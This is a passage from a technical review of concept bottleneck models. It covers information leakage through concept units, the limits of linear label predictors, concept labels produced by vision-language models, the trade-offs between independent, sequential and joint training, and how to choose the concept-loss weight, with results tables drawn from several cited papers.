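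They then trained joint models that pass probabilities to the label predictor, using a low, an intermediate and a high concept weight on each dataset. This gave nine model classes. By their rule for combining CTL and ICL, leakage was higher with missing concepts than with the complete set in eight of the nine. At high concept weights, CTL was usually about the same for both sets, but ICL was still clearly higher with missing concepts. A high concept weight therefore reduces the effect of a missing concept but doesn't reliably remove it.

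The loss of accuracy is also large on real photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, kept a random quarter of the concepts in CUB and a tenth of those in AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 50 classes and 85 concepts. They compared joint bottleneck models with unrestricted networks:

| Dataset | Unrestricted, all concepts | Unrestricted, few concepts | Joint model, all concepts | Joint model, few concepts |
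|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 71.2% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 56.5% |
| AwA2 | 89.2% | 89.3% | 87.5% | 76.3% |

The unrestricted networks hardly changed, because they don't depend on the concept set. The joint models lost 14.5 and 11.2 points. Their average concept AUC fell by less than 2 points on either dataset, so a developer who checked only how well the model detects concepts would probably miss the problem.

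Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and the label predictor to the true concept values. It loses the most accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, because the task loss never reaches the encoder, so the encoder isn't trained to capture what the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of CUB concepts and found that models designed to limit leakage lost more accuracy as the set shrank. With 22 concepts, the independently trained model reached 47.6%, about 9 points below the joint model in the 2025 experiments, whose settings Espinosa Zarlenga reused.

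Leakage probably explains those 9 points, though perhaps not all of them. An independently trained label predictor learns from zeros and ones but receives probabilities at test time, which can also lower accuracy.

### When the label predictor can't combine the concepts

A complete concept set isn't enough if the label predictor is too simple. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, illustrate this with exclusive-or, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. Together the concepts settle the answer. But a linear predictor answers "yes" when $w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + b > 0$, and no choice of weights works:

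- The two "yes" cases require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$.
- The two "no" cases require $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$.

If the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear layer can get at most three of the four combinations right, which is 75% accuracy if all four are equally common. In Debot and Marra's example, the model also has a side channel, a path for unnamed information. The model can learn to encode "the first concept but not the second" and "the second but not the first" in this channel, and the linear layer then only has to add them.

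Without a side channel, the missing combination has to go into the concept units themselves. These outputs would do the job:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Answer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A predictor that predicts "yes" when the sum is above 1.25 is always right, and every output still rounds to the correct concept value. Each unit's output alone determines the answer, although neither true concept carries any information about it by itself. If a user replaces the outputs with the true values, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and only the first row is still right, so accuracy falls from 100% to 25%.

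Letting the predictor multiply the concepts fixes this. The expression $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$ equals the label exactly and uses only the named concepts.

Parisini and colleagues tested the same problem by adding products of concepts to the task formulas while keeping the predictor linear. Leakage was higher in seven of nine model classes, and a high concept weight generally wasn't enough to compensate. In the clearest case, 3dshapes, a linear predictor reached only 0.859 accuracy on the true concepts, but a joint model with a linear predictor reached 0.998, so its concept units must have carried information that the true values didn't. The same comparison can be used as a test after training, since a model that clearly beats its reference accuracy is leaking.

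When concepts were missing from 3dshapes, the joint model gained much less over the reference (0.675 against 0.655), possibly because an encoder already computes the labelled concepts and only has to combine them, but must learn a missing concept from the task loss alone.

The TabularToy result is harder to trust. As printed, the changed task is "yes" when the third concept is true and at least one of the other two is. A linear predictor can solve this perfectly, for example by predicting "yes" when $c_1 + c_2 + 2c_3 > 2.5$. Even using the third concept alone would give about 0.90, well above the reported 0.687. The formula may contain a misprint, or the predictor may have trained badly. Without TabularToy, leakage still rose in at least four of the six remaining model classes.

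Debot and Marra found a similar effect on MNIST-Addition, where the model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits. The digits are the concepts, so the set is complete. Their models with linear label predictors were accurate only if they relied heavily on the side channel, and very inaccurate without it. Models with a neural network as label predictor could be accurate without the side channel. If the linear layer makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each sum, the difficulty is exclusive-or again, because 0 + 9 and 1 + 8 make 9 but 0 + 8 and 1 + 9 don't.

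Training a linear predictor on the true concepts is a more reliable way to check whether it will be enough than inspecting the formula for the label. The formulas for the original dSprites and 3dshapes tasks contain products of concepts, but a linear predictor solved both tasks almost perfectly.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

The reference accuracy is only as meaningful as the concept labels behind it. Expert labels are expensive, so many developers now get labels from vision-language models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from three such models with the labels that come with CUB, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes). The table gives average precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels found).

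| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Label quality varied so much between datasets that a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another. The poor labels on Shapes3d are surprising, because its concepts are plain colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images are too unlike the photographs the models learned from. They add that larger vision-language models might do better but would need much more computation.

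Bottleneck models trained on such labels can still predict answers well. On Shapes3d, where the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object, LF-CBM, which learns its concepts from CLIP's scores, reached an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) but a concept AUC of 0.31. The model trained on the dataset's own concept labels scored 0.99 on both. On CUB, LF-CBM had an F1 score of 0.68 and a concept AUC of 0.25, compared with 0.69 and 0.91 for the model trained on the dataset's labels.

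(These AUCs need some caution. A value of 0.31 is well below the 0.5 of a random ranking, which would mean that the units tend to rank images backwards. Poor labels alone don't obviously explain that, so the order of the models is more informative than the exact values.)

Training a label predictor on labels from a vision-language model therefore tests how well *those labels* predict the answer, and they may predict it for reasons that have little to do with their names. The risk grows when a language model also writes the concept list. Debole and colleagues found "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice" in published concept lists for bird photographs, and avoided this problem in their own experiments by using the datasets' concept lists. Longer lists can also raise task accuracy even when the concepts are meaningless, so a high reference accuracy on hundreds of generated concepts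 is weak evidence that the list is good.

Debole and colleagues report no direct correlation between label quality and leakage, which they measured by how much better linear classifiers predicted the answer from a model's concept outputs than from the true concepts. On CelebA, the model trained on LLaVA's labels scored 0.99, and the one trained on human labels scored 0.41. On CUB, the model trained on human labels scored highest, at 0.10, and the others scored at most 0.02. These scores are hard to compare because models that predict the answer badly also tend to get low leakage scores.

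To catch labeling errors, the developer can have people label a sample of the images and compare their labels with the existing ones. If the existing labels are often wrong, the developer should fix them before interpreting the reference accuracy.

### Choosing what to change

Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one, and an unrestricted network for comparison. The pattern of results points to different remedies:

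| Linear predictor | Flexible predictor | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| close to the unrestricted network | close to the unrestricted network | keep the concepts and the linear predictor |
| well below it | close to it | use a more expressive predictor |
| well below it | well below it | add concepts, or accept a lower ceiling |

A neural network is a more expressive label predictor, but it is harder to interpret. Its answer can still depend on the named concepts alone, but a user can no longer read off how each one contributes. Logic rules or a few chosen products of concepts are a reasonable compromise, though they can be hard to train. One rule-based model that Debot and Marra tested could in principle represent the addition task but failed to learn it until they changed how it learned its rules.

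If even a flexible predictor falls short, the inputs it confuses show where to look for new concepts. Two knees with identical concept values but different grades, for instance, must differ in something the list doesn't cover. (With little training data, a flexible predictor can also fail simply because it has seen too few combinations, so it's worth checking whether more data closes the gap.)

When nobody can label the missing concepts, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based approach with the available data. A developer who still wants a concept-based model can pass only binary concept values to the label predictor and accept lower accuracy, about 0.65 on the reduced 3dshapes data. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers to give the model a controlled way to use the missing information.

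## Choosing independent, sequential or joint training

After choosing a concept set and a label predictor, a developer must decide whether to let the task loss change the concept encoder. Koh and colleagues compared three training schedules that differ on this point, and most later models use one of them or a mixture.

### The three objectives

Independent training fits both parts to the true concept values without connecting them:

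$$\min_g \sum_i \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}) \quad \text{and, separately,} \quad \min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

Here $i$ indexes the training images and $j$ the concepts. The encoder learns to predict concepts from images, and the label predictor learns to predict answers from concept labels. The two are connected only at test time, when the label predictor receives $g(x)$ instead of $c$.

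Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way and then freezes it. The developer runs the frozen encoder on the training images and fits the label predictor to its outputs, $\hat{c}_i = g(x_i)$:

$$\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{c}_i), y_i)$$

Joint training updates both parts together to minimise $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, the weighted sum of task loss and concept loss from the first section.

The task loss can affect the encoder's weights, θ, only through the concept values:

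$$\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat{c}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{c}}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor shows which changes to the concept values would improve the answer, whether or not they make those values more correct. Only joint training uses it to update the encoder.

| Schedule | Task loss can change | Label predictor's input in training | Its input at test time |
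|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | label predictor | true concept values | predicted values |
| Sequential | label predictor | predicted values | predicted values |
| Joint | label predictor and encoder | predicted values, which shift during training | predicted values |

Independent and sequential training therefore produce the same encoder, apart from random variation between runs. They differ only in the label predictor.

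### Accuracy without interventions

These are Koh and colleagues' results from 2020. The standard model is a network of the same design trained without the concept loss.

| Model | CUB task error | CUB concept error | OAI task RMSE | OAI concept RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
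| Standard | 0.175 | – | 0.441 | – |

On CUB, joint training closes almost two thirds of the gap in task error between the other schedules and the standard model. It also has the lowest concept error of the three schedules. But CUB's concept labels are assigned by species, so the lower concept error is weak evidence that the units track visible features more closely. On the knee x-rays, where radiologists rated each image, the joint model has the highest concept error, though only by about 3%.

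All three bottleneck models beat the standard model on the x-rays. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified linear setting, in which the input has $d$ numbers, $k$ concepts depend on the input, and the answer depends on the concepts. Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible model. With a lot of training data, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

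$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

where $r$ is the variance of the concept noise divided by that of the answer noise. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and concept noise a tenth as large as the answer noise, the ratio is 0.11/1.1 = 0.1. If the two noise variances are equal, it rises to about 0.5. A bottleneck helps most when there are few concepts and their labels are cleaner than the answer's. In line with this, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did about as well as the standard model trained on all of them. On CUB, the joint and standard models were more accurate than the others at every amount of data.

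Joint training's advantage on CUB is smaller in a more recent comparison. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a class accuracy of 65.0% for a joint model with hard concept values, 64.4% for an independent model with hard values and 63.9% for an independent model with soft values. Concept accuracy was 95.6% for all three. An unrestricted network reached a class accuracy of 91.9%, so the choice of schedule affected class accuracy far less than the bottleneck did. Hard values may explain part of the difference from the 2020 results, because they can carry less extra information.

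The choice can matter far more when concepts are missing. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) compared the schedules on three datasets with incomplete concept sets. The Morpho-MNIST concepts are properties of handwritten digits, such as thickness, length and slant. The CUB models had 45 of the usual 112 concepts. The MIMIC task was to predict from hospital records whether intensive-care patients survive, using 18 concepts based on organ-failure scores. The table gives task accuracy in per cent, with a label predictor that produces logical rules.

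| Model | Morpho-MNIST | CUB | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, soft values | 45.10 | 53.74 | 82.55 |
| Sequential, soft values | 52.26 | 65.23 | 83.34 |
| Joint, soft values, λ = 0.1 | 98.17 | 72.26 | 83.74 |
| Unrestricted network | 99.99 | 84.35 | 92.74 |

Thickness and slant don't determine a digit, yet the joint model is almost always right. Its concept accuracy is lower than the sequential model's (83.4% against 89.9%), so better concept predictions can't explain the gain. The encoder must be passing information about the digit through the units labelled thickness and slant. On MIMIC, the schedules differ by only about 1 point, even though the unrestricted network is 9 points better than the joint model. Leakage can improve accuracy when the concepts omit information the task needs, but joint training doesn't always achieve that improvement.

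### Accuracy after interventions

On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that the independent model was slightly worse than the others before any intervention but had the lowest error once all ten concepts were set to their true values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports the size of this improvement for an independently trained label predictor, whose RMSE falls from 0.44 with predicted concept values to 0.16 with true ones.

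An independent label predictor is trained on true concept values but used on the encoder's predictions. Suppose the answer is a severity score that is 2 for knees with bone spurs and 0 for the rest, and an imperfect encoder outputs 0.8 when there are spurs and 0.2 when there aren't. An independent label predictor learns $f(c) = 2c$ from the true values. A sequential one learns $f(\hat{c}) = (\hat{c} - 0.2) \times 2/0.6$, which stretches the encoder's narrow range of outputs to the full range of scores.

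| Label predictor | Scores from predicted values | Scores from true values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0 and 2 |
| Sequential | 0 and 2 | −0.67 and 2.67 |

The independent label predictor, trained on true concept values, is exactly right on them and wrong on predicted values. The sequential label predictor is trained on predicted values, so the reverse holds. A joint label predictor also learns from predicted values, so it has the same problem with true values.

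This example has no leakage, because the encoder's output indicates only whether the knee has spurs. So when a sequential or joint model loses accuracy when given true concept values, part of the loss may come from the mismatch. To attribute the loss to leakage, a researcher has to show that it is larger than the mismatch alone would cause. Comparing a joint model with a sequential one is a rough way to do this, since both learn from predicted values.

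On CUB, Koh and colleagues also found interventions more effective on the independent model. They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups in random order. The sequential and joint models passed logits to the label predictor, so a correction had to replace each logit with an extreme value from training instead of 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues suspected that this put those models at a disadvantage. A joint model that passed probabilities responded better to corrections, but its task error before any corrections was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the joint model that passed logits.

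The choice of label predictor can also affect how much interventions help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that predicts the x-ray grade with a linear layer, interventions helped less, even though accuracy before interventions was similar. This happened with independent training too, and they couldn't explain it. A developer should therefore compare schedules using the label predictor that the final model will have.

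### When the background changes

Joint training might make a model rely more on accidental cues, since it rewards the encoder for anything that predicts the answer. Koh and colleagues tested the schedules on images with misleading backgrounds. They cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of scene, such as a forest path. For the test images, they shuffled the pairing, so a species seen on forest paths in training might appear in a coffee shop.

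The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in the training images, and any one background predicts the concept less well than it predicts a species.

The results of the three schedules differ by less than the variation between runs, so the experiment supports bottlenecks in general but doesn't favour any schedule. All three models still misclassified about half the birds, and their concept errors were about 7%, roughly twice those on ordinary CUB. This makes sense because the background determines the species in the training images, and the species determines every concept label, so even an encoder trained only on concepts can learn something from the background. Koh and colleagues call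 this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary concept set to offer the same protection.

### Joint models that beat the true concepts

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tests for extra information more directly. It compares knee models that each use a single concept with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the true value of that concept. A model that passes on only the concept should do no better than the oracle. The table gives the task RMSE for three of the ten concepts and for a model with all ten.

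| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 6 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model beats the oracle for each of the ten concepts, most clearly for concept 10. The true value of concept 10 predicts the grade poorly, with an error of 0.80. A joint model with only that concept's unit reaches 0.44, about the same as Koh and colleagues' standard model, so the unit has in effect become a severity score.

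The sequential and independent models are much closer to the oracle, though they often beat it slightly. The task loss can't explain this small advantage, because it never reached their encoders. Graded outputs can carry extra information on their own, and an encoder's estimate may also be less noisy than one radiologist's rating.

With all ten concepts, the oracle is far better than any trained model. The test can't reveal leakage here or rule it out, because errors in predicting the concepts outweigh any benefit from extra information. One-concept models are an extreme case, since hardly anyone would grade arthritis from one sign, but they show that the concept loss didn't stop the encoder from encoding the grade, even at λ = 1, the weight Koh and colleagues used.

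The same paper estimates how much each concept contributes to the label predictors' answers on CUB and compares the pattern with the oracle's. The patterns share 47% of their variance for the sequential model but only 24% for the joint model. These estimates are imprecise, but the result suggests that joint training also changes what a user would conclude about which concepts matter. The paper concludes that independent training may be the only one of the three schedules that gives interpretable concepts, predictions based on them and useful interventions.

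### CUB without the majority vote

An informal replication on CUB kept the workers' separate labels for each photograph, so recognising the species no longer gave the encoder all the labels for free. For the interventions, it averaged training labels to reduce their noise. The approximate accuracies were:

| Schedule | With predicted concepts | With true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | near 0% | 40–50% |
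| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Joint | 70% | 15% |

Supplying true concept values now makes the sequential model about 10 points worse and the joint model about 55 points worse. The sequential model's drop roughly measures the combined effect of the mismatch and any noise left in the labels. The joint model's much larger drop is good evidence that its label predictor relied on information beyond the concepts. This extra information seemed to be concentrated in the units for concepts that are nearly always absent, because those units have little else to encode.

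The independent model has the opposite problem. Its label predictor memorised the noisy labels of the training photographs and was then almost useless with the encoder's predictions. Independent training is therefore a risky choice when the labels are noisy and the label predictor is flexible enough to overfit them. (These are rounded figures from unfinished work, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact gaps.)

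By contrast, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained joint models on the usual majority-vote labels at λ = 1. Accuracy was at least 98.2% when the label predictors received the true concepts. The two experiments differ in other ways too, including the label predictor's design, but the labels are probably a major reason for the gap. A joint model that responds well to interventions on standard CUB may respond badly on data where labels vary within a class.

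### Swapping parts between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also propose a test that doesn't require true concept values. They train several models separately and connect the encoder of one to the label predictor of another. If both use the concepts as named, the new pair should be about as accurate as the original. Accuracy should fall if an encoder and its original label predictor have learned to use the concept values to carry information in a way that other models don't share.

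On CUB, swapping lowered the joint models' task accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on average. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, some models were trained with a much weaker concept loss. Their task accuracy was nearly perfect before a swap but fell to chance after one, and the agreement between their units and the true concepts also fell to chance.

A large drop in accuracy after a swap is strong evidence that the units don't carry their named concepts consistently. A small drop is harder to interpret. In the CUB replication without the majority vote, encoders and label predictors from different joint models worked well together, even though their accuracy fell sharply when the label predictors received the true concepts. Those models had started from the same pretrained image network and had apparently learned to encode the extra information in similar ways. Models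 trained from scratch were much less compatible. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez started all their encoders from ImageNet weights, so their small drop on CUB doesn't rule out this kind of similarity. Swapping between models that started from different pretrained networks would be a harder test.

### Schedules between sequential and joint

Some developers try to get most of joint training's accuracy while limiting its effect on the concepts. The simplest approach is to train on the concepts first. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, train only the encoder for the first half of training, using the concept loss alone, then train the whole model on the joint objective at a lower learning rate.

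They report that this hybrid's task and concept performance lies between that of sequential and joint training. They also tested how easily an attacker could alter the concepts without changing the answer, by making tiny changes to the pixels until the model no longer detects a concept it had detected before. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on each dataset, and the first dataset is a version of the MNIST digits.

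| Schedule | MNIST with concepts | CUB | OAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts less robust because it ties them to accidental features that predict the answer. However, when their attack tried to change all the knee concepts at once, it moved the joint model's values least, by 0.57 on average, compared with 0.70 for the hybrid and 1.06 for the sequential model. The schedule mattered less than training on attacked images, which cut the attack success rates for the hybrid in the table to 18%, 23% and 1%.

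Robustness to attacks doesn't guarantee fidelity, and the hybrid schedule has no special protection against leakage. In the second half of training, the task loss reaches the encoder just as it does in joint training, and only the concept loss and the smaller steps keep the concept units near their earlier values.

Freezing the label predictor and then training the encoder on the task loss probably wouldn't prevent leakage either. In the CUB replication, a label predictor from a sequential model was more accurate with concept values from joint models than with the values it was trained on. The joint models' values carried extra information that the predictor could already use.

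Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez keep the joint objective but connect one encoder to five label predictors. The encoder receives the average of their task gradients, so a code that suits only one of them is only weakly reinforced. Linear label predictors with the same inputs would converge to the same solution, so training sets a random 20% of each one's concept values to zero. A further training phase discourages the label predictors from relying on concepts that the encoder detects poorly. For the models with the most leakage on the coloured shapes, the full method roughly doubled accuracy after a swap. But if accuracy started near the 20% expected from guessing among five classes, most answers were still wrong. The method brought no improvement on CUB, where the ordinary joint models already did well after a swap.

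#### Allowing soft values only where concepts run out

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method limits where leakage can occur instead of trying to reduce it everywhere. It uses decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions:

1. Train the encoder on the concept labels, and train a decision tree on the true concept values. The tree's questions can't depend on leakage, because it has only seen zeros and ones.
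2. Take the training examples that end up in each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree. Replace the true values of the concepts on that path with the encoder's probabilities.
3. Try to grow a smaller tree from the leaf, with the same minimum number of examples per leaf as before. If the probabilities allow a useful split, add it. Otherwise leave the leaf alone.

Keeping the minimum size the same matters because a lower limit could allow further splits without any extra information. Before growing the smaller trees, Ragkousis and Parbhoo also calibrate the probabilities, so that concepts given a probability of 70% are present about 70% of the time.

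In one example from CUB, the available concepts can't distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, so both species end up in the same leaf. The added split predicts the red-bellied species if the probability of a solid breast pattern is below 70%. A user can see that this split depends on the encoder's confidence, and can stop at the earlier leaf and accept a less certain answer.

The method also measures leakage at each added split. If a split divides a set of examples $s$ into two parts, $s_1$ with a share $p_1$ of the examples and $s_2$ with a share $p_2$, the information gained about the answer is

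$$H(y_s) - p_1 H(y_{s_1}) - p_2 H(y_{s_2})$$

This approximates Makonnen and colleagues' measure of the information the outputs add once the true concepts are known, but it also shows which groups of examples have the leakage. For one group of handwritten digits, the split gained 0.230 bits and raised accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo also applied the method to the encoder of a joint model, the split for the same group gained 0.968 bits and accuracy rose to 80.7%.

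With decision trees throughout, the mixed model classified 47.4% of birds correctly, compared with 46.5% for the hard model and 55.6% for an ordinary sequential model. Its accuracy was also between the other two on MIMIC, but on Morpho-MNIST it was slightly better than the sequential model. The mixed model therefore suits users who need to know which answers depend on leakage better than it suits those who want to recover the accuracy lost to missing concepts. Large trees are also hard to read, as Ragkousis and Parbhoo acknowledge.

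### A case where the schedules perform alike

Joint training doesn't always use the encoder's freedom. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) used concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning, where programs called agents learn by trial and error to earn rewards. In one simulated game, two agents cook and deliver soup. Each agent's network predicts concepts such as the other agent's position and the number of tomatoes in the pot, then uses those predictions to choose the agent's next action. The simulator supplies the true values for the concept loss.

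Grupen compared joint training with a version that blocks the gradient between the action-choosing part and the encoder. Blocking the gradient approximates sequential training, except that both parts learn at the same time. The two versions earned similar rewards. In a different game, where agents clean up pollution and collect apples, Grupen replaced every predicted concept of jointly trained agents with its true value at each step, and their reward fell very slightly.

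These concepts describe most of what an agent needs to know, so extra information would probably add little. But Grupen compared the schedules only in the easiest kitchen, where each agent can succeed without the other's help, and tested the effect of true values in another game. The results don't show whether jointly trained agents would leak more in a harder game or with fewer concepts.

### Reasons to prefer each schedule

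Joint training remains the usual choice. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* notes that most papers report joint models with soft values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also uses Koh and colleagues' joint objective for its new design. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared all three schedules for finding defects in images of manufactured objects. Joint and independent training performed similarly, and the paper used joint training because it separated defective images from normal ones slightly better. Such a small gain is a weak reason to choose joint training if people will rely on the concepts.

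Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give better arguments for letting the task loss reach the encoder. Concept labels may be noisy, especially if a language model produced them, and an encoder trained to match them closely learns their errors. The useful meaning of a concept such as "large" or "damaged" can also depend on the task. They add that training on concept labels alone doesn't guarantee that the encoder detects the concept itself. If wings always appear against a blue background, the encoder may learn to detect the background. But joint training doesn't remove that problem, and a unit adjusted by the task loss may no longer match the definition users have in mind. Correcting the labels, or defining "large" for the task before labelling the images, keeps the meaning explicit.

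*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) uses sequential training as a compromise. The task loss doesn't change the encoder, and the label predictor learns from the same kind of values it will receive at test time, unless someone corrects a concept. Sequential training is a sensible default for a model whose users will read the concepts but rarely change them. If experts will check and correct most concepts, independent training is usually better, as long as the concept labels are reliable.

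Independent and sequential training are easy to compare because they share an encoder and usually differ only in a small label predictor. A developer can fit one label predictor to the true concept values and another to the encoder's outputs, then compare their accuracy after realistic numbers of corrections. A joint model is worth considering if it is clearly more accurate than both before any corrections. The developer then needs to check whether the gain comes from better concept predictions or from leakage. Concept accuracy, interventions and the leakage scores can help distinguish the two.

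## Setting the weight of the concept loss in joint training

Joint training requires choosing a weight, λ, for the concept loss. Koh and colleagues note that the joint model becomes an ordinary network as λ approaches 0, and approaches a sequentially trained one as λ grows without limit. Between these extremes, λ determines how far the task loss can move each concept unit away from its label.

### The two pulls on a concept unit

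Take a model whose label predictor is a single linear layer that receives logits. The logit $\ell_j$ is an unbounded score for concept *j*, and $\sigma(\ell_j) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell_j})$ converts it to a probability. The layer gives class *k* the score $z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\ell_j$, and the softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities $p_k$. With cross-entropy as the task loss, the slope of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to one logit is

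$$s_j = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, w_{kj}$$

The concept loss is also a cross-entropy, and its slope is $\sigma(\ell_j) - c_j$. The joint loss therefore has the slope

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_j} = s_j + \lambda\,(\sigma(\ell_j) - c_j)$$

Training moves the logit against this slope, so a positive value lowers the logit and a negative value raises it.

The class probabilities sum to 1, so $s_j$ also equals $\sum_{k \ne t} p_k (w_{kj} - w_{tj})$, where *t* is the true class. In this form it's easier to see where the pressure from the task loss falls. Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a crow and gives a probability of 60% to crow, 30% to raven and 10% to gull. The label predictor has these weights:

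| Concept | Crow | Raven | Gull | $s_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 2 | 2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Wedge-shaped tail | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Black eyes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pressure is strongest on the tail, which separates crows from ravens, the two classes the model is most likely to confuse. The eyes get no pressure because the label predictor gives that concept the same weight for every class. If the model later gives crow 98%, raven 1.5% and gull 0.5%, the pressure on the tail unit falls from 0.7 to 0.035. Task pressure therefore falls mainly on concepts whose weights differ widely between classes, and on images that the model still gets wrong.

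Now suppose that a concept is present ($c_j = 1$) but the task loss pushes its logit down with a constant $s_j$ of 0.05. The two pulls cancel when $\sigma(\ell_j) = 1 - s_j/\lambda$:

| λ | Predicted probability at the balance point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | none |

At λ = 0.01, the concept loss pulls the logit up with a strength of at most 0.01, which is too weak to offset the downward pull of 0.05. The logit keeps falling, and the unit ends up marking a present concept as absent.

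These numbers are invented for illustration and depend on two assumptions. One is that each logit can move freely for each image, but in a real encoder the same weights produce the logits for all images. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for a linear concept layer, the concept loss changes those weights in proportion to the concept error times the network's activations. The two pulls therefore have to cancel only when summed over the training images, although a large encoder can still adjust the logits for many images almost independently.

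The other assumption is that $s_j$ stays constant, but in practice it shrinks as the label predictions improve. If the label predictor can give a confident, correct answer from the true concept values, even a small λ can eventually bring the unit back to its concept label. The lasting push away from that label comes from images that the label predictor would get wrong, or be unsure about, even with the true concept values.

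With squared errors and a linear label predictor, the balance can be solved without holding the task pressure constant. Let $r_0$ be the error in the answer when the label predictor receives the true concept values. If the concept values can move freely, the joint loss is lowest when concept *j* has moved by

$$\hat{c}_j - c_j = -\frac{r_0\, w_j}{\lambda + \sum_i w_i^2}$$

and the remaining error is $\lambda r_0 / (\lambda + \sum_i w_i^2)$. Suppose ten concepts each have a weight of 0.3, and the true values give a severity grade that is 0.5 too high. At λ = 1, each concept value moves by 0.08 and the error falls to 0.26. At λ = 0.01, each moves by 0.16 and the error falls to about 0.005. Koh and colleagues scaled the x-ray concepts to a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 0.16 is small compared with their typical prediction error of about 0.5. Ten small distortions can therefore remove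 almost the whole error in the answer while barely affecting concept accuracy.

(If the label predictor receives probabilities instead of logits, the task term gains a factor of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is at most 1/4. The same label-predictor weights then exert less pressure on the logit.)

### Why CUB tolerates a small weight

Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the highest task accuracy among models that kept high concept accuracy on validation data. This gave λ = 1 for the knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for CUB. The CUB value is still in use, and *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) lists it for its own CUB bottleneck model. On the x-rays, however, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 to train a control model that neglects the concepts, and giving that model the true concept values made it slightly worse.

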